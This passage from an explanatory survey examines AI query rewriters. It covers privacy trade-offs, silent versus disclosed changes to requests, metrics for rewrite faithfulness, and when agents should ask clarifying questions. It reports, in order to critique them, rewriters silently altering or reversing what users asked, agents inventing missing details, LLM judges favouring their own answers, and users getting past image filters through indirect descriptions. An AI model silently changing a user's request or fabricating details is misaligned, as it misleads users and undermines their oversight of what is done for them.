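GPT-4o answered 79.5 percent correctly when it saw the full question, so the best rewriter recovered only about a third of the gap. With PAPILLON, the local model did worse than it had without help.

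What a rewriter fails to protect depends heavily on what its developers chose to reward. Huang and colleagues also retrained their rewriter with parts of the reward missing. Without the privacy term, the share of general requests that leaked an unnecessary detail rose from 8.0 to 49.7 percent. Without the term for essential details, the share of those details that survived in medical questions fell from 71.0 to 29.9 percent. Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, found a similar effect when they tuned PAPILLON's prompts for answer quality and for how many people would fit the user's description, but left the leakage of names and other identifiers out of the objective. Leakage rose for four of the six local models, including the largest Qwen model, where it went from 35 to 67 percent.

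Privacy rewriters omit details deliberately, but they also make ordinary mistakes that have nothing to do with competing aims. Huang and colleagues found that 7.2 percent of rewrites, across the methods they compared, introduced a sensitive detail that the original question didn't support. One rewrite added a pet Chihuahua to a question about a child who suddenly turned pale.

Some systems replace a private detail with an invented one. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared this with deleting the detail, using an automatic score for answer quality. When the user wanted a specific task done, a false health detail did far more damage than a missing one, because the remote model solved the problem for the wrong condition. When the user wanted a sympathetic response, an invented detail worked slightly better than a missing one.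 Some categories may contain few examples, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but a false premise could plausibly harm the answer to any request that depends on facts.

A rewriter can hide the purpose of a request and still fulfil it. In *Ask Without Telling* (2026), a local model turns parts of a task into mathematical problems and rewrites them as unrelated stories. The remote model's best guess about the real context was never right, yet the system completed every subtask in the benchmark, using between five and eight rounds of consultation on average. A rewrite that looks nothing like the request can therefore serve the user faithfully, as long as a system that still has the original request puts the answer back into context.

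### Does a good aim justify silence?

Operators may restrict what their services do, and some requests shouldn't be carried out as written. In either case, the service can refuse openly, change the request openly or change it silently. A user who gets a refusal can rephrase, object or go elsewhere. If the service makes a picture of an unnamed leader and explains that it doesn't depict real politicians, the user can decide whether the substitute is useful. Without the explanation, the user may conclude that the model is bad at likenesses and keep trying. Silently changing the email to Sandy is worse, because a user who only skimmed it might send it.

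There is a good case for changing some requests, because a modified picture is often more useful than none and refusals have drawbacks too, as Gemini's refusals of harmless prompts showed. The case for hiding the change is weaker and depends on whether the operator's aim would still succeed if the user knew about the change.

A rewriter can still protect privacy or make images more diverse after telling the user what it does. The local model can tell the user what it left out without revealing anything to the remote one. Telling people that the system varies race and gender when they don't specify them doesn't make the pictures less varied, except where someone then asks for a particular person. Google accepted that such a request should be followed.

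Disclosure is harder when a rewrite is made for safety, because an explanation can help people get around a rule. OpenAI's testers obtained pictures of public figures by describing them without their names, and the company warns that users can ask for "red liquid" instead of blood. A service might reasonably keep the details of its filters secret, but it can admit that it changed a request without explaining how to defeat the filter. Users can already tell roughly where the limits are from open refusals. When OpenAI ran 500 prompts that were likely to produce public figures, the system refused 63 percent. Another 36 percent produced pictures without a public figure, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of those came from prompts that the rewriter had altered. In Sarkar and colleagues' study, a rewriter turned explicit requests into acceptable stories, and a short notice of the change would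 also have left the safety rule intact.

Telling users about every added brushstroke would be tiresome, and few would read the notices. A change matters more when it removes or contradicts something the user stated, such as a named politician or an Uber. Even then, aims like engagement and cost are more likely to depend on the user not knowing. Someone who learned that a video service had altered their search to keep them watching, or that a chatbot had trimmed their question to save money, might well turn the rewriter off. An operator may want to avoid that, but the chance that the user would object is a reason to tell them.

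## How can faithfulness be measured?

An operator that wants its rewriter to put the user's request first needs a way to measure *F*(*q′*), how well a rewrite fits the request and its context. Nobody can compute this directly because the user's intent, *I*, isn't written down. Every measure compares *q′* with a stand-in for *I*, such as the user's words, a rater's guess at what the user meant, or what the user did next. Each stand-in leaves something out, so the same rewrite can score well on one measure and badly on another.

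Suppose a user wants a vegetarian restaurant near the station for six people on Friday, for under €30. The rewriter asks for a highly rated vegetarian restaurant near the station on Friday evening.

### Counting conditions

The most direct method is to list the conditions in both versions and match them up.

| Condition | User's request | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | yes | yes |
| Near the station | yes | yes |
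| Friday | yes | yes |
| Six people | yes | no |
| Under €30 | yes | no |
| Evening | no | yes |
| Highly rated | no | yes |

Two scores follow from the table:

Recall = stated conditions that survive / all stated conditions = 3/5 = 0.6

Precision = rewritten conditions that *q* or *c* supports / all rewritten conditions = 3/5 = 0.6

Dropped conditions lower recall, and unsupported additions lower precision. Reporting the two scores separately is better than averaging them, because they call for different fixes. A rewrite that contained only "vegetarian restaurants near the station" would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4. One that kept all five conditions and added five unsupported ones would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5.

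Both scores count every condition equally, which users don't. With a weight *wᵢ* for each stated condition, and *sᵢ* equal to 1 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't, recall becomes

Weighted recall = Σ *wᵢ* *sᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

If "vegetarian" has a weight of 3 and the other four conditions each have a weight of 1, a rewrite that loses only "vegetarian" scores 0.57, instead of the 0.8 it would score with equal weights. But only the user really knows how much each condition matters.

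The result also depends on who writes the list. If the user had mentioned dinner earlier in the conversation, the context would support "evening", and precision would rise to 0.8. A check that only looks for the numbers can also miss how conditions relate to each other. It would accept "a table for six at eight" as a rewrite of "a table for eight at six", because both contain the same two numbers. A rewrite can also be a request for the wrong thing even when every word in it has a source, as with the crepe cake recipe.

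### Similarity scores

Cosine similarity is popular partly because nobody has to list any conditions. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, as a dense retriever does, and the score compares the directions of the two vectors:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. A system that uses the score as a check accepts any rewrite whose score reaches some threshold, such as 0.9.

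The restaurant rewrite shares the request's topic and many of its words, so its similarity may stay high even though two of the five conditions are missing. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists edits that change a sentence's meaning but hardly change its wording, including attaching a description to a different noun (for example, giving the otter's scarf to the cat), swapping who does what to whom, and adding a negation.

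The problem is partly how researchers have defined similarity. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the usual scale gives its lowest score to texts on different topics and hardly accounts for negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grants that differ only in whether funding "may be available" or "may very well be available". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

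Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, tested 29 embedding models on this kind of change. They started with a sentence *s* and a paraphrase *p*, then made a third sentence, *f*, by altering one part of the meaning of *s*. For example, they changed "you need to get somebody like Warren to do it" to "you don't need to". A model gets a case right if it places the paraphrase closer to the original than the altered sentence:

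Triplet accuracy = share of cases in which sim(*s*, *p*) > sim(*s*, *f*)

The table shows how often the models got it wrong.

| Change to the sentence | Altered sentence at least as close as the paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Word replaced by its opposite | 31% |
| Negation added | 29% |
| Roles swapped | 21% |
| Detail deleted | 10% |
| Word replaced by a more general one | 9% |

The figure for deleted details is probably a poor guide to dropped conditions, because Li and colleagues kept only altered sentences that a separate model classed as contradicting the original. A request that leaves out "for six people" doesn't contradict one that includes it. *ALEE* (2026), a newer test in many languages, found that embedding models detect negation more easily than opposites or swapped roles, though no model got every case right.

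Embedding similarity is also weak on numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions like "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two possible answers, such as an investor with a 20 percent stake and one with 5 percent. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best result for any model and number format was 74 percent. This test is harder than noticing that €30 has become €50, because the model has to work out which number meets the condition, but the results still give little reason to trust similarity scores to catch a changed price limit.

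Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a similarity check in a working AI system. The check compared rewritten instructions with the originals and raised an alarm if the score fell below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96.

Raising the threshold would not have fixed this. The harmful rewrites scored between 0.83 and nearly 1, and 15 faithful ones scored between 0.87 and 0.99. Even the best thresholds, chosen using the correct labels, had a balanced accuracy of only 0.57 on one set of instructions and 0.55 on the other. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful rewrites caught and the share of faithful ones accepted, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores were least useful for changed quantities and for "must"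 weakened to "should", much as in the vendor-summary handoff.

Frias explains the failure by how people edit sentences. Reversing an instruction may take one word, while a faithful paraphrase can replace nearly all of them. The overlap between two texts is

Overlap = |words in both texts| / |words in either text|

In the audit's test sentences, reversals had an average wording overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full paraphrases about 0.06. A score that mostly follows wording will therefore rank many reversals above faithful paraphrases. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same overlap, the two strongest embedding models put the paraphrase closer to the original 79 to 90 percent of the time. So embeddings contain some information about meaning, but a fixed threshold can't separate it from wording. The audit was small, with ten sentence pairs per condition, and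 covered only one deployed check in depth.

### Two papers that rely on similarity

In *Rewrite What Matters*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained mRewriter-R1 to translate and reorganize questions in various languages before another model answers them. More than 95 percent of its 2,750 rewritten maths problems had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the originals. The researchers took this as evidence that the rewrites stayed close in meaning.

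Its appendix reports a more direct check, in which only 89 percent of the rewrites kept every important number from the original problem. If both checks covered the same problems, at least about 6 percent of the rewrites lost a number and still scored above 0.9. Some of these losses may be harmless, for example if the rewriter spelled out a number as a word. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting isn't perfectly lossless, but a maths problem with a missing number may have no answer.

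Keeping the numbers isn't enough either. In one of the paper's examples, a Chinese problem describes a mother called Emily, whose children include Amy. The rewriter's first English version kept all the numbers but called the child Emily too. A later step restored the name Amy, and the paper presents this as resolving an ambiguity in the query, although the translation had introduced it.

*CQC-RAG* (Sun, Liu and Shao, 2026) depends even more on rewrites that keep the same meaning. The system words each question in five ways and prefers answers that hold up across all five, which makes sense only if all five mean the same thing. Sun, Liu and Shao sampled 500 questions from each of two datasets and found average similarities of 0.93 and 0.94, above the system's threshold of 0.85. They conclude that their rules for the rewriter preserve the user's intent.

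The paper prints one set of rewrites for a complicated question about talks between Britain, France and a third country. The original question identifies the third country as the source of the Warsaw Pact's top operatives, even though the Pact had its headquarters in "the nation called the nobilities commonwealth" (apparently Poland). Three of the four rewrites put the commonwealth's headquarters in the third country. A reader could probably still find the right answer from the clue about the operatives, and one example isn't enough to estimate an error rate. But similarity scores are bad at detecting this kind of swapped relation, and an average score of 0.94 can't rule out more of them.

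### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For a restaurant request, this means that every restaurant that satisfies the first version also satisfies the second. If *q* and *c* together entail *q′*, the rewriter has added nothing. If *q′* entails *q*, it has lost nothing. A classifier can estimate both probabilities, and the lower one serves as the score:

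*E* = min[*P*(*q* and *c* entail *q′*), *P*(*q′* entails *q*)]

In the example, entailment fails in both directions. A highly rated vegetarian restaurant near the station with a €60 menu satisfies the rewrite but not the request, and a cheap lunch place with poor reviews could satisfy the request but not the rewrite. Unlike a similarity score, the two probabilities show whether a rewrite narrowed or broadened the request. When a rewrite narrows "restaurants" to "Michelin-starred restaurants", entailment fails only from the request to the rewrite.

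The check has to include the context. Otherwise it would reject "San Francisco" as a rewrite of "near me".

Entailment matches faithfulness more closely than similarity does, but the classifiers that estimate it make mistakes. Frias tried one as a replacement for the similarity check. It had an AUC of 0.83 on one set of altered instructions but 0.53, close to guessing, on a set written separately, so a team that tested it only on its own examples would have thought it worked.

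### Asking questions about the text

Instead of comparing two texts as a whole, an evaluator can write questions about the original and see whether the new version gives the same answers. With *n* questions,

Question score = (1/*n*) × number of questions with the same answer from *q* and *q′*

In the restaurant example, the question "How many people?" has the answer "six" in the request and no answer in the rewrite. Questions based only on the request can't detect additions, so the evaluator also needs questions based on the rewrite. For example, "What rating does the restaurant need?" has an answer in the rewrite but not in the request.

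*When Less is More* (2026) used questions to study context compression, in which one model turns a passage into a small set of vectors and a second model tries to reconstruct the passage from them. Some passages contained deliberately false statements, such as that Einstein was born in France. If the reconstruction put his birth in Germany, the model had replaced the passage's content with its own knowledge, which the paper calls knowledge overwriting. The false statements matter because a model could answer questions about true ones correctly without having kept anything from the passage.

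Another set of questions tested relations, including who did what to whom, what a pronoun referred to and what an exception covered. One passage described some dwarves as funny, "except maybe Thorin". A reconstruction that made Thorin the funny one would keep nearly all the words but reverse the exception.

The table compares small and large compressors when each vector stood for about four tokens (words or parts of words). BLEU is an older score that counts the short word sequences two texts share.

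| Compressor | BLEU | Questions about altered facts | Questions about relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

The larger compressors reproduced more of the wording but got more of the questions wrong. BERTScore, which compares texts using embeddings, was at least 0.995 for every Qwen model, so it did not reveal the problem either.

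These models had to reconstruct passages from vectors, which is quite different from rewriting a request they can read in full, so the result doesn't show that larger rewriters are less faithful. In AppSci-Bench, the strongest orchestrators lost the fewest details. Still, the reconstruction failure resembles GPT-5's mistake with *The Night We Met*.

Question tests miss anything nobody thought to ask about. They can also miss a lost detail if the model answering the questions supplies it from memory. They work best when answers are short. It's easy to ask about the party size, but hard to write a question that tests whether a request for a "relaxed" dinner has kept its tone.

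### Translating back

A round-trip check translates a text into another form and back again, then looks for differences. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, applied this to 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. A language model translated each rule *x* into a logical formula *y*, translated the formula back into English as *x′*, and then translated *x′* into a second formula, *y′*:

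*x* → *y* → *x′* → *y′*

A program called a solver then looked for any situation in which one formula would be true and the other false. If none existed, the formulas were equivalent and the rule passed. This is a big advantage over comparing English sentences, because the solver can prove that two formulas match instead of estimating whether they do.

Without any repairs, 45 to 67 percent of the rules passed, depending on the type of rule and whether Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did the translating. When a rule failed, a language model diagnosed which of the three translations had gone wrong and redid it. This raised the pass rates to between 79 and 86 percent.

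Amrollahi and colleagues tested whether passing the solver's check indicated faithfulness by using an entailment model to compare each original rule with its English reconstruction. They counted a rule as having drifted if the model found a contradiction or no real connection between the two. Rules that failed the check drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed, so passing is some evidence of faithfulness, but about 16 percent of the passing rules had also drifted.

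These drift figures are rough because the entailment model raises false alarms. It judged only 42 percent of passing rules equivalent to their reconstructions, partly because it classed wordier text as stricter. One of the paper's authors checked a sample by hand and judged 13 of 14 passing formulas fully faithful. The same author also judged 8 of 11 failing formulas faithful. For those 8, the mistake was probably in the later translations, which exist only to run the check. The sample is far too small to establish how much better the passing rules were.

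A bigger problem for rewritten requests is that the check misses any mistake that remains after the round trip. Suppose a rewriter drops "for six people". Translating the shortened request into search filters and back won't restore the party size, so the two sets of filters will agree. An unsupported addition like "highly rated" will go undetected for the same reason. Round trips are better at exposing unstable translations, such as an exception that turns into a rule on the way back. To find a dropped condition, someone still has to compare the result with the user's original words.

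### Good results from a bad rewrite

Users care about results, so it's tempting to skip the rewrite and score what comes out. If *r′* is the result of *q′*, an evaluator can score it against either version of the request:

Execution score = *S*(*r′*, *q′*)

User's score = *S*(*r′*, *q*)

The executor that answered "2015" for *The Night We Met* would get full marks for carrying out the request it received, but none for answering what the user asked. Any test of a complete system should therefore judge results against the user's original request and its context.

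Even the user's score doesn't measure faithfulness. A search that ignores the party size may happen to return a restaurant with a table for six. Kotte's rewriter kept the meaning of the question about doing "homework" on stocks, but the search still failed. Someone who looked only at results would praise the rewriter for the restaurant search and blame it for misunderstanding the user's question about stocks.

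Results also depend on how sensitive the downstream model is to changes in wording. According to *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), adding a negation to a question changed GPT-5.6 Luna's answer only 48 percent of the time, and the averages for six other models ranged from 29 to 63 percent. Comparing answers before and after rewriting could therefore easily miss a dropped "not", because a downstream model that ignores negation gives the same answer to both versions.

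When a task depends closely on the details of a text, its results can reveal damage that similarity scores miss, as they did in *When Less is More*. Models in that study answered questions that required combining several facts from compressed passages. Their F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 24.1 percent with the smallest Qwen compressor to 14.6 percent with the largest.

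Qi and colleagues' rewriter was clearly useful overall, correcting 402 answers that had been wrong without rewriting and spoiling 110 that had been right. But these totals don't show how many of the 110 were spoiled because the rewriter changed the problem, and how many because the downstream model did worse on a faithful rewrite. An engineer would need to fix the first kind of error by giving the rewriter more accurate instructions, and the second by choosing different wording.

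### Human raters and LLM judges

People can notice things that a formula misses, but they need a clear question. Li and colleagues asked two annotators whether the altered sentences differed in meaning from the originals, and each said yes for at least 98 percent of the pairs, which were mostly blunt contradictions. Raters have a harder job when a request has become only slightly more specific. On Sarkar and colleagues' three-point scale for intent, for example, they have to decide what "somewhat the same" means.

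Researchers often report agreement between raters as Krippendorff's alpha:

*α* = 1 − *Dₒ* / *Dₑ*

*Dₒ* is the observed disagreement between raters and *Dₑ* is the disagreement expected by chance. High agreement doesn't prove that the raters are right about what the user meant. Ten raters could all read "good restaurants" as "highly rated restaurants" when the user meant somewhere quiet.

LLM judges can check far more rewrites than people can, but there is little evidence that they do so reliably. The agreement figures for Sarkar and colleagues' judge and for PAPILLON's both concern the quality of answers. A judge of rewrites must instead assess only whether the new request asks for the same thing as the original, regardless of whether it is clearer or more useful.

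The closest evidence comes from the legal rules, where an LLM judge had to find the first translation that changed the meaning. Claude's answer matched the human annotator's in 7 of 11 cases. GPT-5.2 attributed 84 percent of the failed traffic rules to the first translation when instructed to check the translations in order and stop at the first error, but 9 percent when instructed to consider all three together. With a difference that large, at least one set of verdicts was badly wrong. Using Claude instead of GPT-5.2 for only the diagnosis raised the final pass rate for traffic rules from 83 to 91 percent.

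A model may also be too lenient when it judges its own answers. In one test of CQC-RAG, the share of trivia answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 60.4 to 57.8 percent when the model that wrote the answers also judged them. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to self-preference. That's plausible, but they didn't test the same judge on another model's answers, so the model may just be a weaker judge. The drop was much smaller on their harder dataset, at 0.3 points.

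### What users correct

The user is the only person who can say for certain what they meant, which makes a correction like "I said under €30" unusually good evidence. A developer could count the share of rewritten requests that lead to one:

Correction rate = requests the user corrects / requests rewritten

Search engines can also count how often people retype a query, as Ren and colleagues do for WeChat. But people may retype a query because the rewriter misread the first one, because they changed their mind, or because the results gave them a better idea, and the count doesn't distinguish these reasons.

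A low correction rate can also mean that users didn't notice the change. In Mittal and colleagues' survey, participants expected more serious agent failures to be harder to notice, so the worst changes may be the least likely to appear in the logs. Some users will give up instead of correcting the system. Showing people how the system interpreted their request could raise the correction rate even if the rewriter stayed the same, and a developer who treated every correction as a new error would wrongly conclude that the rewriter had got worse.

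### Putting an evaluation together

A good evaluation should start with a more accurate record of what the user meant (*I*) than the typed request. Volunteers could write down what they want before they see any output, mark the conditions they consider essential, and then type a request as they normally would. Raters would label each condition as stated, clear from the context, or known only to the user. The rewriter should keep the stated conditions and those that are clear from the context. It should lose marks for inventing values for conditions known only to the user, but not for leaving those conditions out.

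The test also needs rewrites that the measures are likely to score wrongly. In Frias's design, each original has two pairs of rewrites, one pair in similar words and the other in different words, and each pair has a faithful version and an unfaithful one. An automatic score that can't tell the two versions apart within each pair shouldn't be used to approve rewrites. Someone other than the developer should write some of the examples, because the entailment model did so badly on instructions from a separate source.

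Different checks can then handle different conditions. Ordinary software can compare numbers, dates and names exactly, as long as it recognizes that "six" and "6" are the same. Questions work better for roles and exceptions. An LLM judge can assess vaguer wording. It should preferably be a different model from the rewriter, and it should see *q*, *c* and *q′* but not the final answer, so that a well-written answer can't influence it. People should check a random sample of the rewrites the judge accepts as well as those it rejects, to find out what it misses.

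Result quality needs to be scored separately from faithfulness, by comparing the same downstream model's answers to the original request and to the rewrite. Sarkar and colleagues did not make this comparison in their study.

Averages are a poor way to report rare but serious mistakes. A rewriter that keeps 99 percent of all conditions could still be unacceptable if the other 1 percent includes allergies. Finding no errors in a small test is also weak evidence of safety. If *n* independent, randomly chosen rewrites contain no reversed conditions, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate of such rewrites is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean rewrites, the rewriter could still be reversing a condition in one request in a hundred.

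## When should the system ask the user instead of choosing a meaning?

Measures of faithfulness can reveal a bad rewrite, but they don't determine what a rewriter should do when it has to send something now and the request has two plausible meanings. Suppose the vegan user whose parents eat meat types "good restaurants in San Francisco". The system has five options.

| Option | What the system does |
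|---|---|
| Pass through | Sends "good restaurants in San Francisco" unchanged |
| Choose silently | Adds "vegan" without telling the user |
| Choose and say so | Adds "vegan" and tells the user |
| Cover several readings | Searches for vegan restaurants and for restaurants of every kind |
| Ask | Asks whether the restaurant has to be vegan, then searches |

Passing the request through leaves the ambiguity to the downstream model. That works well if the downstream model can return something for each meaning, as a search engine can. A model that gives a single answer must still choose one meaning, and if it doesn't have the context, it will choose on worse evidence than the rewriter had.

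A system can cover several readings of a request when the results can be shown together, such as two short lists of restaurants. This doesn't work for actions like booking a table, because the user wants only one booking.

### What an answer is worth

A system should ask the user when the expected gain from the answer outweighs the burden of asking. Decision theorists worked out this rule in the early 1960s, based on what they call the value of information.

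Let *a* be something the system could do, such as sending a particular rewrite, and let *U*(*a*, *I*) be how much that is worth to a user whose intent is *I*. If the system acts without asking, the best it can expect is

*V*(act) = max over *a* of Σ *P*(*I* | *q*, *c*) *U*(*a*, *I*)

If the user's answer would settle what they meant, the system could pick the best action for each intent, so asking is worth

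*V*(ask) = Σ *P*(*I* | *q*, *c*) [max over *a* of *U*(*a*, *I*)] − *k*

where *k* is the cost of asking. Both sums run over all possible intents.

Say there is a 0.7 probability that the user wants a vegan restaurant. A suitable list of restaurants is worth 1 and an unsuitable one is worth 0.

- A silent guess is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70.
- A stated guess is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.94, if the user always corrects a wrong guess and a correction costs 0.2.
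- Asking is worth 1 − *k*.

Asking therefore beats the silent guess if the burden of answering is less than 0.30, but it beats the stated guess only if that burden is less than 0.06. The second limit is lower because every user has to answer a question, while only the 30 percent whose request the system misread have to correct a stated guess. Covering both readings is worth 1 minus the burden of reading a longer result, so it can beat all the other options when the two lists are short.

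The value of a stated guess depends on the user noticing when it is wrong. If users notice only half the errors, that value falls to 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.82, and asking becomes the better choice if it takes less than 0.18 off the full value of 1. If serious errors are the hardest to notice, as Mittal and colleagues' survey suggests, 0.82 may be the more accurate estimate when an error would be serious.

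The calculation changes much more when the system can't undo a mistake. Suppose the request is "delete the old drafts folder", two folders fit the description, and neither has a backup. Deleting the right one is worth 1 and deleting the wrong one is worth −5. A silent guess with a 70 percent chance of being right is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.80, which is worse than doing nothing. Telling the user afterwards doesn't help, since the folder is gone. Asking is better than guessing if interrupting the user subtracts less than 1.80. Even if it subtracted only 0.06, the system would have to be more than 99 percent sure of the right folder for guessing to be better.

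These numbers are invented, and a real system would have to estimate them. Bad estimates have a fairly small effect on the value of a stated guess. If the true probability of the vegan reading were 0.5 instead of 0.7, a silent guess would be worth 0.20 less than estimated, but a stated guess that users always corrected when it was wrong would be worth only 0.04 less.

The formula for asking also assumes that the user knows the answer. If they could answer only half the time, and the system otherwise guessed silently, asking would be worth 0.85 − *k*, which is less than 0.94 even if *k* were zero. A stated guess is probably better than a question for people who can't say what they want in advance but recognise a wrong result when they see it. Asking is also useless if the answer wouldn't change the result. For example, the system doesn't need to know who is eating if the only good restaurants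 open tonight are vegan.

### What people do

People seem to weigh roughly the same things. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, asked 125 people to imagine situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks, "What drinks do you have?" They could list everything, list only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted. When they didn't know which kind the customer preferred, they tended to list all the drinks if there were two of each kind, but were more likely to ask if there were four.

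A second experiment, with 120 people, used instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. People were much more inclined to ask when there were two cabinets instead of one, but a third made no clear difference. They were also somewhat more inclined to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. The seriousness of a mistake had a smaller effect than the presence of any doubt. People were rating imagined situations, so their answers may not match what they would do in a real kitchen, where asking can be slightly annoying.

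### Models that notice but don't ask

Language models have often answered ambiguous questions without asking for clarification, even when they could identify the ambiguity. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 trivia questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most of the models correctly identified more than half of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, and several identified over two-thirds. But when the models had to answer the questions instead, even those that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5 percent of the ambiguous ones.

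The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent skill at spotting ambiguity came from applying that label too often. The study also labeled each response as an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question, with no separate label for an answer that covers several readings. For "Who played Annie?", naming three actresses is surely better than asking which film the user meant. The models were also old, and the newest one from OpenAI was GPT-4.1.

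Giving the models relevant passages from Wikipedia made them even less likely to ask, although the passages couldn't reveal which film the user had in mind. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat supporting material as a sign that they can answer the question. A rewritten prompt full of added detail might have a similar effect on a downstream model, though the study didn't include any rewritten prompts.

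Agents that use software tools have shown the same tendency. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests, including Noisy-ToolBench, in which agents tended to make up missing details instead of asking for them. In another test, ten models asked too few questions, and the problem got worse as conversations went on.

Data from real use is more encouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of 500,000 occasions when it stopped work, it did so 35 percent of the time to offer a choice between approaches and 13 percent of the time to clarify a vague or incomplete request. But Claude itself classified these stops, Anthropic warns that they may not have come at the right moments, and the figures leave out the times Claude Code guessed when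 it should have asked.

### Long tasks with a detail removed

Researchers need to know what information is missing to test whether agents ask for it when they should. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took long tasks that models could already do and removed one or two pieces of information from the instructions, such as a threshold, a file's location or the form of the final product. They then ran agents on each altered task several times to see whether the missing detail mattered. Agents always failed some tasks without it, had mixed results on others, and reliably worked it out in the rest. This produced 285 altered tasks from three existing benchmarks.

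The agents tried each task with and without a tool for asking questions of a simulated user who knew the missing details. The table covers 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for using software tools. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Full instructions | Details missing | Details missing, agent could ask | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
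| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

When they could ask questions, three of the four models recovered more than half of the loss. The scores of 100 percent are partly due to task selection, because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and a third model had each solved at least once. Some of the loss may therefore be due to chance on a repeat attempt, but not most of it.

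GPT-5.2 asked the user in nearly every attempt. Agents could reliably work out the missing detail in 20 of the 100 tasks, so GPT-5.2 must have asked in at least 85 percent of the attempts at those tasks too. Opus 4.5 did slightly better while asking less often.

Models that asked sensibly in one setting sometimes asked rarely or never in another. On a benchmark of software repairs, Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11 percent of attempts and solved 79 percent of tasks with or without the tool for asking questions. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Both models may have relied on the code for whatever they needed. GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent of attempts, and its score rose from 69 to 91 percent with the tool, so the code evidently lacked some of the information needed.

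Telling an agent how busy the user is changes how much it asks. Pu and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 on the 100 MCP-Atlas tasks three times each with different notes about the user. When the note described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions, and asking raised its average score for partial progress by 16.7 percentage points. With no note, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When the note described a supervisor sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The 62 extra questions it asked without a note added 6.6 points, while the 80 more it asked with the supervisor note added only 2.3. This is what the value-of-information rule would predict if the agent asks its most useful questions first.

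Vague wording can do more harm than a missing detail. In some versions, the researchers replaced a detail with a phrase like "the file" or "an appropriate color" instead of deleting it. Agents often responded with a confident but wrong assumption, whereas a missing detail sometimes prompted them to ask. If a rewriter doesn't know which file the user meant and writes "the relevant file", it may remove the downstream model's best clue that it needs to ask.

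### Choosing a question worth asking

A system that decides to ask still needs a good question. One approach is to choose the question that reduces uncertainty the most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

*H* = −Σ *P*(*I*) log₂ *P*(*I*)

Information gain is the amount by which an answer is expected to lower the entropy, *H*. If two possible meanings have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, *H* is 0.88 bits, so a question whose answer shows which one the user meant gains 0.88 bits.

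Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used this idea to train a small model as a separate clarifier. It monitored an agent handling simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Each time the agent used a tool, the clarifier could ask the simulated user a question or do nothing. The average success rate across five agents rose from 23.6 to 27.3 percent. The clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task but added only 0.3 steps in total. When a larger model without this training did the same job, it asked 2.6 questions per task, and success fell slightly, to 23.0 percent.

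The improvement is small. With 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, each agent gained fewer than two successes in the shop and fewer than three at the airline. The agents also failed most tasks for reasons other than missing information. Qwen3-8B succeeded only 18 percent of the time when it received the user's full intentions at the start, compared with 15.4 percent without them. The more useful result may be that the success rate rose, levelled off and then fell as the researchers raised the limit on questions. They suggest that the additional conversation distracted the agent, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that even neutral exchanges lowered accuracy.

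Information gain doesn't measure how much a mistake would matter. Settling the restaurant question gains 0.88 bits, and so does settling which folder to delete, although deleting the wrong folder is far worse. The answer to a question can also provide plenty of information that makes no difference to the task.

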